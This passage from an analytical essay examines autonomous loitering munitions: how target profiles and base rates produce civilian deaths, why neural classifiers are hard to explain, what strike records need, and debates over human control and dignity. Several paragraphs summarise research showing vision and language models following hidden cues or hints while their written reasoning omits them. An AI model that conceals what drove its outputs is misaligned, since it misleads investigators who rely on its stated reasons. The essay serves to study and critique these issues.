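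In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) had already concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. She relied on similar Ukrainian analysis of its components and on its behaviour in combat, where it selected targets independently and flew in groups that coordinated by visual markings.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a third case, in which ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. In Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), he calls the attack a test that his side never put into wider use. This case is the closest of the three to the munition over the road,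 because the drones were apparently looking for people, but it also has the least evidence.

The Insider reports that the drone at Zaporizhzhia had been trained to recognise propane tanks, failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, who was 41, and Roman Karpii, who was 48. If that report is right, the drone's calculations might have involved tanks, terrain and a building, but nothing that represented the three people. Even a complete record of its target recognition would not explain their deaths without an account of who sent it to a petrol station and what they expected to happen to anyone standing nearby.

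### Why a match is not a legal reason

A target profile usually covers more than its designers want to hit. Article 36's simplest example is a landmine. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150. Because the profile is only a weight, a child or a goat can set off a mine meant for soldiers. Narrowing a profile reduces such errors, but the weapon then misses more of its intended targets when their sensor readings fall slightly outside the profile.

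The same problem arises with better sensors. Article 36 describes a user who wants to destroy armoured vehicles with a weapon that reacts to engine heat. Civilian cars have warm engines too, so the user has to know that they fit the profile before she can judge what the weapon will do on a particular road. For people, the organisation's *Targeting people* (2019) lists contours, features and gestures as the "proxy indicators" that sensors can capture. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured, and its usefulness depends on how reliably the two occur together.

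On the road, the proxy has to support several inferences. The warm shape and the long shape suggest a man with a rifle, and the rifle suggests that he is a fighter. A fighter is a lawful target unless he is surrendering or incapacitated. The munition makes only the first inference. The commander made the second when she chose the profile, and nobody checked whether the man was surrendering or incapacitated.

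A better camera would help only with the first step. Suppose ten fighters and thirty hunters on the road are carrying rifles. A munition that recognised rifles perfectly would match all forty people. Its makers could truthfully report that it had made no errors, even though three quarters of the people it matched were civilians.

Intent and surrender are harder still, because they often depend on what a movement means. A man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from someone behind him. The software can measure his speed and direction, and designers can add "running towards the checkpoint" to a profile, but the running is still only a proxy for hostile intent. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that participants in its workshop argued for limiting reliance on machines partly because some rules of IHL call for judgements in context that "cannot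 be translated into technical indicators".

Soldiers also use proxies, because no one can see a person's legal status. A sentry infers it from clothes, weapons and behaviour. Unlike an autonomous weapon, he can notice something nobody listed beforehand, such as the sheep, and change his mind about what the rifle means. He can also say afterwards what he took it to mean. A match becomes a reason to attack only through this kind of judgement.

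Some proxies are much more reliable than a long warm object. Hardly anyone except an armed force operates an air-defence radar, so a weapon that homes in on the radar's signal has very likely found a military target. People on foot rarely emit such a distinctive signal.

### Hand-written rules and trained networks

How much anyone can say about a match also depends on how the developers built the classifier. They might write rules, such as one for the road that counts an object as an armed person if it is warm, between 1.4 and 2 metres tall, moving at walking pace and crossed by a straight shape at least 70 centimetres long. After the strike, an engineer with the recorded measurements can check each condition. She can report that the straight shape measured 74 centimetres, and that the munition would not have attacked if the shape had measured 69. The family might find the rule appalling,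 but they could understand it and argue about it.

A trained neural network has no such list. Developers show it many images that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The network may respond to the length of a rifle, to posture, to a mixture of features that has no name, or to something in the background that often appeared with armed people in the training images. An engineer can repeat the calculation and obtain 0.91 again, but its several million multiplications don't provide a condition that anyone could discuss. Some methods estimate which parts of an image affected a score, but their results need careful interpretation.

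Despite this opacity, a network whose weights no longer change normally gives the same score to the same image, and testers can measure how often it is right on a given set of images. They cannot easily predict which other images it will score highly, because the boundary between a match and a non-match has no description shorter than the network itself. Article 36 also considers profiles that a system constructs while in use, in which case the boundary would also move after testing.

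Developers accept the opacity because rules of the kind just described work badly. A man who crouches is no longer 1.4 metres tall, and half a rifle may be behind a tree. A network trained on many examples of crouching men and half-hidden rifles can handle both. Arguably, then, the less explicable classifier might kill fewer people by mistake. But while a commander using the rule can justify the criterion itself, one using the network has to justify her trust in test results, so she needs to know what the tests included.

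The labels matter for the same reason. Avengers Labs uses 5 million annotated battlefield frames, in which the targets include infantry as well as tanks and artillery. Someone who labels a small figure as infantry presumably relies on the picture and on knowing where it came from. Almost anyone in a trench at the front is a soldier, so the label will nearly always be correct. A network trained on such frames learns what people at the front look like, but it has little chance to learn how soldiers differ from farmers, because few farmers appear in the frames.

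### Unfamiliar conditions and delay

That network could do very well in tests at the front and badly on a road between two villages, because test results apply to conditions like those of the test. Snow, smoke, an unusual camera angle or a local habit of carrying long hoes on the shoulder can all change the error rate. The score may not fall when errors become more common, since a network can give 0.91 to an image unlike anything in its training.

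Developers know this and collect more varied data. According to the Ukrainian ministry, another of its platforms, Brave1 Dataroom, holds images from different weather, times of day and kinds of sensor. But that platform concentrates on intercepting aerial targets, and the shape of a Shahed attack drone varies far less than the appearance of people. Even with more data, developers still need to find out which conditions it does not cover.

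A delay between release and strike makes this worse. The source who spoke to Janes gave the Hornet a range of more than 200 kilometres. At an assumed speed of 120 kilometres an hour, flying 200 kilometres takes an hour and forty minutes. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert's warning that a system error on a flight of that distance could make a drone a danger to civilians or to its own side.

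The people in the area can change during the flight, even if the munition works perfectly. The commander assessed the road at 19:00 on the basis that farmers were indoors. If a bus broke down at 19:10 and its passengers set off home on foot, the munition would apply the same classifier and threshold to a different group of people. A match would then be weaker evidence that a person was an intended target.

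### How many of the people it flags are fighters

For example, suppose that 1,000 people, 10 of them fighters, use the road while the army keeps such munitions above it. The system flags 95% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else as targets.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Others | 9.9 | 980.1 | 990 |
| Total | 19.4 | 980.6 | 1,000 |

On average, the system flags 19.4 people, of whom 9.5, or about 49%, are fighters. If the munitions struck everyone flagged, they would hit slightly more civilians than fighters. The system wrongly flags only a small share of civilians, but there are 99 civilians for each fighter, so it makes about as many wrong flags as correct ones. Statisticians call the share of fighters among everyone on the road the base rate.

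Suppose that an officer defends a strike by saying that "the system was 99% accurate on civilians". This is true in the sense that the system left alone 99 of every 100 civilians on the road. But an investigator asking about the dead man needs to know what share of the people the system flags are fighters. Most listeners would probably take the officer to mean that the man was 99% likely to have been a fighter, when the right figure is about 49%. With a probability that low, it is hard to see how there could be no doubt about whether he was a civilian.

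Overall accuracy is also a poor defence of the system. It classifies 989.6 of the 1,000 people correctly, or just under 99%. A system that never flagged anyone would score exactly 99%, because it would classify all 990 civilians correctly.

With the same error rates, about 9% of the people on the road would have to be fighters for 90% of those flagged to be fighters, and about half would have to be fighters for that share to reach 99%. Restricting the area and the hours can therefore raise the share more than improving the classifier, if the restriction actually leaves out civilians. If hoes and scythes raised the false positive rate from 1% to 3% on this road, only about 24% of the people flagged would be fighters.

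The meaning of the classifier's score also depends on a base rate. Suppose half the people in the test images were armed, and 91% of those who scored 0.91 were armed. If only one person in a hundred on the road is armed, and the images are otherwise similar, only about 9% of the people logged there with a score of 0.91 will be armed.

A human sentry with the same error rates would also be wrong about half of the people he picked out. But he can look again, call out, or ask someone who knows the village. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 99% of the people both checks identified as fighters would be fighters. Running the same classifier on the next image is not an independent check, because a scythe that looked like a rifle in one image will probably look like a rifle in the next.

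## What technical explanations and recorded data can show

An investigator who reads "armed person, 0.91" in the log will ask an engineer what in the image produced that score. Engineers have several ways to answer, and most produce something anyone can look at or read, such as a coloured picture or a sentence. The investigator needs a faithful answer, one that identifies what actually caused the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, sets the strict standard that an explanation for an image should identify every region that substantially influenced the output, and no others.

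The log doesn't show whether the score came mostly from the long object or from the stone wall behind the man. If the engineer says that the object raised the score, this will sound right because a person would have looked at the object too, but only a test on the network can show whether it is correct.

### Models that people can read

The surest way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model simple enough to read. A handwritten rule, such as the one that requires a straight shape of at least 70 centimetres, is the whole calculation, so an engineer who reads it out gives a complete account of it. But if a neural network estimated the object's length, the rule explains only what followed from that estimate.

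Some researchers build image networks that are partly readable. On the road, such a network might score each small patch of the image separately and add up the scores. The engineer could then report how much the patches with the long object contributed. Designers still have to test these built-in explanations. *Soft-CAM* (2025) covered the patches that its medical-image model rated most important, one after another, and recorded how quickly the model's confidence fell. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) replaced its network's weights with random numbers and found that the explanations changed a great deal, as they should.

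### Heatmaps

Most image networks are not built this way, so engineers try to explain them from outside. A saliency map colours each part of an image according to how strongly it affected the score. In the simplest version, the software calculates the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is the rate at which the score S would change if the brightness x of one pixel increased slightly. After the road strike, the investigator would probably see a grey picture of the man with a bright patch over the long object.

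Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map like this can look right and have almost nothing to do with the network. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, which destroyed what the networks had learned. Maps made from the plain gradient changed, as did maps from a method called GradCAM, but maps from another method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize which label went with which image. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

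The failed maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and needs no training. Such a map would trace the man on the road and his rifle even if the network's weights were random.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the test, arguing that its result depends on the images used. When the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

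Many later tests use deletion. They cover the parts of the picture that are brightest on the map, and the score should fall quickly if the map is faithful. But a picture with a black square in it is unlike the training images, so the score may fall because of the square. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that different measures of faithfulness often disagree about which method is best, and that a deliberately absurd kind of map has beaten leading methods on some of these measures.

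A heatmap's faithfulness can also depend on where the images come from. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) ran one pedestrian detector on two sets of street footage and tested heatmaps for 300 pedestrians from each. The deletion score correlated closely (0.70 to 0.82) with how strongly the detector had responded to the person, so a simple comparison of confident and doubtful detections was of little use. When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar strength, the heatmaps from one set were still less faithful across the middle of the strength range. An army that has checked its heatmaps on one town's streets can't assume that they work on another's, let alone on infrared images taken from the air.

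### Tests on military and aerial images

There seems to be no published faithfulness test on military images of people. The nearest evidence concerns vehicles, seals and a fishing boat.

MSTAR is a public set of radar images that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to distinguish the ten kinds of military vehicle in MSTAR, and it was right 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained the network again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

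This result proves that a network can identify the vehicle from the ground alone, since the training and test images share backgrounds. It doesn't prove that the first network used the ground, because only the second was limited to it. Other results make it more plausible that the first did too. Shaya cites an earlier study in which heatmaps of a 97.6% accurate network highlighted the background for six of the ten vehicles. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, the accuracy of Shaya's network fell from 96.8% in the scenes it had trained on to 22.8% in new ones. A network that received only the vehicles did better in the new scenes, at 30.8%.

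Pretraining on about 180,000 radar images didn't fix the problem either. The pretrained network did 4 to 6 points better than the ordinary one when the vehicles were blanked out. The two performed about equally on whole images, so a buyer who saw only the headline accuracy could not have noticed the difference.

*On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained to find seals in drone images of Glacier Bay, Alaska. When the researchers masked the seals, the detector missed them about 97% of the time, which is good evidence that it relied on the animals and not on the surrounding ice. In one failure, it reported a patch of black ice as a seal with a confidence of 0.58. The heatmaps highlighted the ice, presumably correctly, but didn't explain what made it look like a seal. Similarly, if a weapon's detector classified a person on a road as armed because of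 a long object they were carrying, a perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight the object whether it was a rifle or a hoe.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a defence manufacturer and a German research institute, gives an example of how a heatmap might still help. A submarine's software cannot classify a ship as military or civilian. The heatmap shows that a harpoon raised the military score, and the crew can see that the ship is a fishing boat. The example is an illustration and not a test, but this is a sensible use of a heatmap, and it works because the crew knows what a harpoon on a fishing boat is for.

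### Changes that would have altered the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. The engineer might report that if the object had been 20 centimetres shorter, the score would have been 0.79, below the threshold of 0.85, and the munition would have flown on. The man's family could understand this answer because it resembles a question they might ask themselves, whether he would be alive if he had left the hoe at home.

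Counterfactuals are the most trustworthy explanations of an opaque network in the narrow sense that engineers can check them directly, by editing the image and running the same network on it. But many changes might have lowered the score, including a cooler background or a different stride, and an engineer who mentions only the object has chosen one of them.

The result can also depend on how the engineer edits the image. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, masking a seal removed about 97% of detections, while blurring it removed only about 21%. Software that fills the gap with realistic scenery can itself change a model's answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image generator to remove one object from each of 500 photographs, and one model then changed its answer to a question about 9.4% of them. When the generator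 redrew the same photographs with nothing removed, the model changed 3.6% of its answers. An engineer who erased the long object from the infrared image would need to run the same control.

### Reasons written by a language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. It might output "the man is carrying a rifle across his chest and keeping to the shadows", which is close to what a soldier would say. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes work on such a model for MSTAR's radar images.

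Such a sentence may be true of the man even if what it describes did not cause the score. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* comes closest to testing this for something like the long object. The researchers gave eight models pairs of photographs that differed by one object and measured how far removing it shifted each model's answer. They also checked whether the models' written reasons mentioned the object more often when its removal had shifted the answer more. For reasoning written before the answer, the average correlation was 0.20 on one set of photographs and 0.13 on the other, where zero would mean no connection. For explanations written after the answer, the correlations were somewhat higher, at 0.30 and 0.26. On a cruder measure the same models scored around 90% or higher, but mainly because removing one object seldom changed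 the answer.

Models can also follow a misleading cue without mentioning it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed a small model 50 scenes of coloured shapes that it had described correctly. When they added marks pointing to a wrong answer, the model gave that answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of these its explanation didn't mention the marks. When they added a misleading written hint too, the model was wrong in 49 scenes, but only 6 of its explanations mentioned neither cue. Most mentioned the hint but not the marks. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) had already found in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that even models specialised for reasoning rarely mention subtle biases in an image.

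There is more evidence for models that work with text alone. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 of them on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A different way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% overall, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the working notes mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. A strike record that kept only the final answer would leave out most mentions of this kind.

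*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. This is fair, since every explanation leaves things out. A soldier who says "he had a rifle" without adding that a briefing had led him to expect one hasn't necessarily said anything false, but an investigator would still need to know about the briefing. In *McCann*, what the soldiers had heard about a car bomb and a button was central to explaining why they fired.

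These tests did not use the strongest models available, and a stronger model's explanations of what influenced its output may be more reliable. For now, an investigator should treat a model's written reason as a hypothesis about what influenced the output, and test it by editing the image.

### What a record of the strike must contain

All of these methods need the original material. Nobody can make a heatmap of an image that no longer exists, or test a network after an update has replaced its weights. For the road strike, the record would have to contain at least the following.

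| Record | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|
| The images exactly as they entered the classifier | Whether the munition locked on to the man or a fence post, and whether he raised his hands |
| The software version and the network's weights | Whether the same image produces 0.91 again |
| The target profile and threshold, with the names of those who set them | Whether the munition used the profile that the commander had approved |
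| Scores for everyone in view, over the whole flight | Whether the man matched steadily or in a single image, and whom the munition passed over |
| Position and time, with their margins of error | Whether the man was on the road or in his yard |
| Operator actions and radio messages | Whether anyone could have called the munition back, and whether they tried |
| Orders, intelligence reports and test results | What the commander knew at 19:00 and why she trusted the munition |

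Ordinary video is not enough for the first row, because compression can alter the pixels enough to change the score even when the image looks the same to a person.

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder of roughly this kind for robots, which they called an "ethical black box". *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes the device, which would continuously store what a robot's sensors detect, the commands it sends to its motors, its internal status and the high-level decisions of its software. A rugged case would protect the data, and each entry would carry a date and time. Storage is limited, so new data would overwrite the oldest. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours, but some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds, which would cover little more than the dive on the road.

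Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for the device in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) later tested the process of using one in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it by comparing the robot's data with the witnesses' testimony. The comparison is important because a log can record when a machine moved but not what the people around it thought it was doing.

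*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), summarising the original proposal, suggests that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That may be true of a robot that works through written rules. The munition over the road does no ethical reasoning, so its record could contain only the numbers in its calculations. The orders and intelligence would never pass through the munition, so somebody at the command post has to preserve them separately.

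### Destroyed munitions, jammed links and secrecy

A loitering munition destroys itself when it works as intended. Its recorder would sit close to the warhead, and armour heavy enough to protect the recorder would reduce the munition's range. Ukrainian experts have recovered readable data from Russian drones of the type used at Zaporizhzhia, but no army can count on data surviving, and the wreckage may lie where only the enemy can reach it.

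The munition could instead transmit its data before it dives. If the infrared camera has 640 by 512 pixels, stores two bytes for each and takes thirty images a second, forty minutes of raw images come to about 47 gigabytes. That would fit on a memory card, but a weak radio link could not carry it. A single image takes about two thirds of a megabyte, so the munition might be able to send the last one with its score, position and time. Even this fails when the enemy jams the link. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want weapons that can finish an attack without a link, so the weapons for which a record matters most will often be used where it is hard to recover.

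Much of the record doesn't depend on the munition surviving, because the software, profile, threshold and orders all exist before launch and the command post can keep copies. If everything on board is lost, the investigator will still know what the munition could have attacked and on whose authority, but she may never find out whether it dived at the man or at the fence post behind him. An army can foresee that gap before it releases the weapon, so it can't reasonably treat it as bad luck afterwards.

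Even when the information needed for an explanation exists, an army may withhold it. Armies have real grounds for secrecy, because an enemy who knew the profile and the threshold could teach his fighters to carry their rifles differently or drape them to look like hoes. A court or an investigator with security clearance could still examine the full record in private, but the family might receive only a summary that they can't check. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* points out that civilian rules on automated data processing already impose duties to explain, including to people whom the processing harms. It proposes a legal requirement for weapons too, which would rule out some kinds of system. Diplomats have not yet agreed whether any such rule should refer to "traceable" systems, "explainable" ones or both.

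### Predictable and understandable systems

A commander has to decide whether to trust a munition before the strike, and records and explanations of the strike come afterwards. Holland Michel's (2020) study for UNIDIR, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, examines two distinct properties, predictability and understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can make sense of why it does it. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of military AI, lists both among the things people mean by "transparency", along with explainability, interpretability and reliability.

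A system can be predictable without being understandable, and vice versa. Testers can forecast an opaque network's error rate in familiar conditions without understanding how it works. The handwritten rule is easy to understand, but the commander still can't predict whom it will kill, because she doesn't know who will walk down the road or what they'll be carrying.

Before the release, the commander mainly needs to predict what the weapon will do, while an investigator afterwards mainly needs to understand what happened. Understanding also helps with prediction. Tests on MSTAR alone would lead a buyer to expect 99% accuracy everywhere, but someone who knew that the vehicles in those images can be identified from the ground around them would expect much lower accuracy in new terrain. Understanding is most useful to the commander when the road differs from the test site, as it usually will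 in a war.

Neither property has an agreed minimum level. In 2020, UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's study, said there was too little clarity about how to measure or enforce appropriate thresholds.

### The argument that human decisions are opaque too

Defenders of opaque systems can reply that armies already rely on soldiers, whose decisions are also opaque. Nobody can inspect a soldier's brain to find out why he fired. He may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with his decision, and he can't replay the moment without the target's rifle to see whether he would still have fired. Armies trust him because of his training and record. If a network has a better record in relevant tests, it seems inconsistent to reject it for being opaque.

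An engineer can investigate what caused a network's output by rerunning the network and varying one thing at a time, which no investigator can do with a soldier's decision. It would be unreasonable to demand a complete account of every weight in a network when nobody demands one of every neuron in a soldier's brain. People also accept opaque tools in other fields. For example, a doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing how it works if trials have shown that it is effective.

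The doctor still has to explain why she gave that drug to that patient. Similarly, an investigator who asks a soldier why he fired wants to know what he took the man to be doing and why he thought this justified shooting, not what his neurons were doing. He might lie or deceive himself, but she can test his answer against the other evidence. If he fired because he disliked the man's clothes, he had a bad reason and is answerable for it, whereas the munition has no reason of this kind to give.

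A language model makes this difference less obvious because it produces claims that an investigator can test, perhaps more consistently than a frightened soldier would. If, in ten years, a model's stated reasons nearly always matched what drove its outputs, the commander could use them as excellent evidence of how the system had interpreted the image. Even if that interpretation was correct, someone would still have to decide whether killing the man was lawful and warranted.

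The argument also depends on what "well-tested" means. Commanders know much about when soldiers make mistakes, such as when they are tired or afraid, and can plan for it. A network can fail in ways nobody thought to test, as the radar images suggest. So a commander may reasonably rely on an opaque classifier only if she can justify her trust in its tests and explain why the remaining errors were acceptable.

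Suppose that the recorder on the road survived and every method worked. The investigator learns that the munition locked on to the man and not the fence post. The image shows a hoe, and when the engineer edits it out, the score falls from 0.91 to 0.30. The software had no fault, and the profile was the one the commander had approved. The man's family now knows more about how he died than most families of people killed in war do. The record also helps test the commander's reasons, because it includes the two reports she relied on and their common source. But she still has to answer whether those reports were good enough to treat anyone on that road with a long object as a fighter.

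## Whether a human must select and engage each target

On the strictest view of human control, force against a person is explicable only if a human identified that person and decided to strike him. By that standard, no intelligence report would have been good enough, because the commander made her decision before anyone had seen the man.

A human can identify someone in this sense without knowing his name, as a soldier does when he sees an armed man beside a wall and shoots him. The human doesn't have to watch the strike either. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, describes a weapon that enters a building full of civilians and attacks only a senior military commander inside. He thinks people could keep meaningful control over it, partly because a human chose the target and the weapon strikes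 soon after its release, in a confined space. The strict claim would also allow this weapon, as long as it finds the right man. If it killed the commander's cousin because their faces were alike, the human would have decided to kill the commander but not the cousin.

The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro comes closest to stating the strict claim as a rule. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force without "human determinations of its moral and legal legitimacy in each and every case". He wants a treaty that makes this duty explicit. Kahn (2022) calls the position "Prohibitionism".

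Asaro's phrase does not specify what counts as a case, and Article 36's demand for control over "individual attacks" is ambiguous in the same way. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, repeats the demand and adds only that control over "overall operations" is not enough. The commander's release might satisfy this demand if the whole forty minutes counts as one attack, but not if each dive counts as a separate one.

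Roff and Moyes, writing with Article 36, concede that one attack can involve several uses of force against several targets. They worry that armies with autonomous weapons will call larger and larger operations a single attack, until the commander knows almost nothing about the places where her weapons strike. They would therefore require a human order before a weapon moves from one attack to the next, but this rule doesn't require a human to choose each person. Heyns doesn't require this either. He thinks someone must deliberate at some point in the decisions that lead to an attack, but "not necessarily as far as every individual release of force is concerned". So some of the best-known advocates of human control don't fully hold that a human must select and engage each target, although their arguments may still support that claim.

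### Reasons about one person

The commander's reasons for attacking armed men on that road did not come from anything she knew about this man. Someone who holds the strict claim can argue that a reason for killing a person must be about that person, and that only a human who has considered him can have such a reason.

Heyns objects that people who program or release autonomous weapons decide to kill "in advance, in the abstract, and based on hypothetical scenarios". He compares this with the mandatory death penalty. He writes that there is wide agreement that a legislature violates the right to life if it orders judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. A judge must be free to decide that another punishment is sufficient in the case before her.

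The road case is in one respect worse than a mandatory sentence, because a court holds a trial and finds that the defendant meets the criteria before sentencing him, whereas on the road only the classifier determines that the person meets them. But the comparison is weaker for soldiers. A judge punishes a defendant for something he did, so his circumstances affect what he deserves. An enemy soldier in a trench is a lawful target because of the army he belongs to, whatever he deserves, and learning more about his life would not usually change that.

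Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. He thinks the law was at fault partly because the legislature had decided beforehand that a certain category of people could be killed. The ruling is a less convincing example, since the minister would still have had to decide about one particular aircraft. The passengers' innocence was also probably a sufficient objection to the law by itself.

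The best reply to this argument is that a reason for attacking everyone in a trench is also a reason for attacking each soldier in it. A human who selects a target may have no more specific reason. An operator who sees six warm pixels and a long shape has much the same evidence as the classifier, and if he strikes, his only reason is that the man looked armed. But he might also notice something the profile leaves out, such as sheep nearby, so human selection makes a reason specific to that person possible but doesn't guarantee one.

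### The chance to hold fire

According to Heyns, force in war has had to be legal, and a human has also had to think it necessary and warranted in the particular case. He argues that autonomous weapons remove the second requirement. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for the Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

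Human Rights Watch and IHRC attribute such restraint to empathy and the psychological burden of killing. They add that empathy can restrain people only if they control whom to target and when to fire.

Of the arguments for the strict claim, this one is the most relevant to explanation, because a justification includes the judgement that the force was warranted as well as lawful. Suppose the figure on the road was a fifteen-year-old fighter. He might have been a lawful target, and an operator might still have let him go. The commander had judged that fighters on this road were worth killing, but she never had the chance to make that judgement about him in particular.

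The argument's obvious weakness is that human feelings also make soldiers kill people they should spare. Heyns calls human compliance with IHL "appallingly low" and accepts that fear, fatigue and revenge lead to mistakes and even atrocities. If soldiers no longer make the decision, neither their anger nor their mercy can affect it. Stigler shows that such restraint happens, but not how often. The commander can also show some restraint, for example by excluding small figures from the profile, but only in cases she thinks of beforehand.

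### Dignity

The argument from dignity would apply even if the weapon never made a mistake. Heyns, following the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, holds that the right to life protects a "dignified life" and not merely survival. A fighter whom the enemy may lawfully kill keeps his right to dignity. In Heyns's view an autonomous weapon violates that right because it reduces him to an object to be destroyed and leaves him no way, not even a futile one, to appeal to the other side's humanity. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that these weapons rely on algorithms that "reduce people to data points". The ICRC's 2018 blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* reports that some states have made this argument in the Geneva talks.

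Philosophers disagree about how much the argument proves. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2018) notes that several have criticised campaigners for relying on dignity. Susanne Burri, for example, thinks a robot attacking an enemy combatant is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey.

Older weapons are a bigger problem for the argument. A soldier under shellfire can't appeal to a gunner ten kilometres away, and he is treated as an object about as much as the munition's target is. Heyns admits that many targets in modern war have no real chance of appealing to anyone. He replies that war has not so far completely excluded the hope of it, and that everyone would be worse off in a world without that hope, but this seems to make little difference to the soldier under shellfire.

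Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, argues that killing in war has to remain compatible with treating the enemy as a person, and that when an autonomous weapon attacks, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die. The commander would reply that she decided. She did decide that anyone who matched the profile would die, but people's intuitions differ over whether this decision acknowledged the man at all.

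*Crimes of dispassion* argues that systematic killing dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as their targets, and that authorisation and routine erode the moral constraints on those who kill. This is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on anything the person being killed could know or feel. But it would also apply to a human operator who selects forty targets in a shift, so it isn't clearly a reason to require human selection.

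In the dignity argument, Heyns and Human Rights Watch object to a person dying for a reason like "He matched the profile, and we had judged that anyone who matched it was a fighter." That reason is still an explanation, so the argument doesn't show that nobody can explain the man's death.

### Attacks and single strikes

Opponents of the strict claim can point out that it goes well beyond IHL, which doesn't require commanders to identify each person they attack. Even the ICRC, which counts each strike as a separate attack, lets the commander judge in advance.

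In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman make the fullest case for staying within existing law. They oppose a ban and want states to apply the law of war to each new system through legal reviews, and to develop shared standards gradually as the weapons appear.

The law's silence on whether a human must select each target proves little. States had little reason to require this when they wrote Protocol I in 1977, because hardly any weapon could search for a person. Asaro argues that the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity already implicitly require human judgement. Roff and Moyes infer from Article 57 that people must make this judgement attack by attack. Both readings are reasonable, but they only support requiring human judgement about attacks. Requiring it for each person targeted would take a moral argument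 or a new treaty.

The rules for policing are much closer to the strict claim. In its 2015 general comment on the right to life, which Human Rights Watch and IHRC quote, the African Commission states that police using advanced technology must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". For armed conflict, the Commission asks only that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets be subject to meaningful human control.

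### Weapons faster than people

Some weapons would be useless if a human had to choose each target. Anderson and Waxman give the example of American warships, whose defences have long been able to target incoming missiles automatically while humans monitor the system. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the radar picks it up 12 kilometres away, the crew has 40 seconds before impact, or five seconds for each missile if eight arrive together.

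This is a good argument against requiring a human to select every target, but it doesn't refute the strict claim, which concerns force against people, because nobody is inside the missile. Anderson and Waxman themselves say that such "machine-on-machine" encounters raise fewer legal and ethical problems than fighting in a city.

They also describe a case in which the target is a person. Small armed robots scout ahead of infantry in a town where snipers are hiding. At first, a robot alerts a human, who decides whether to shoot. In a later version, the human can only veto the robot's attack. Later still, the robot fires on its own and asks for authorisation only when it estimates that civilian harm could exceed a set level. Jamming, or an enemy whose weapons react faster than people can, might lead armies to make these changes.

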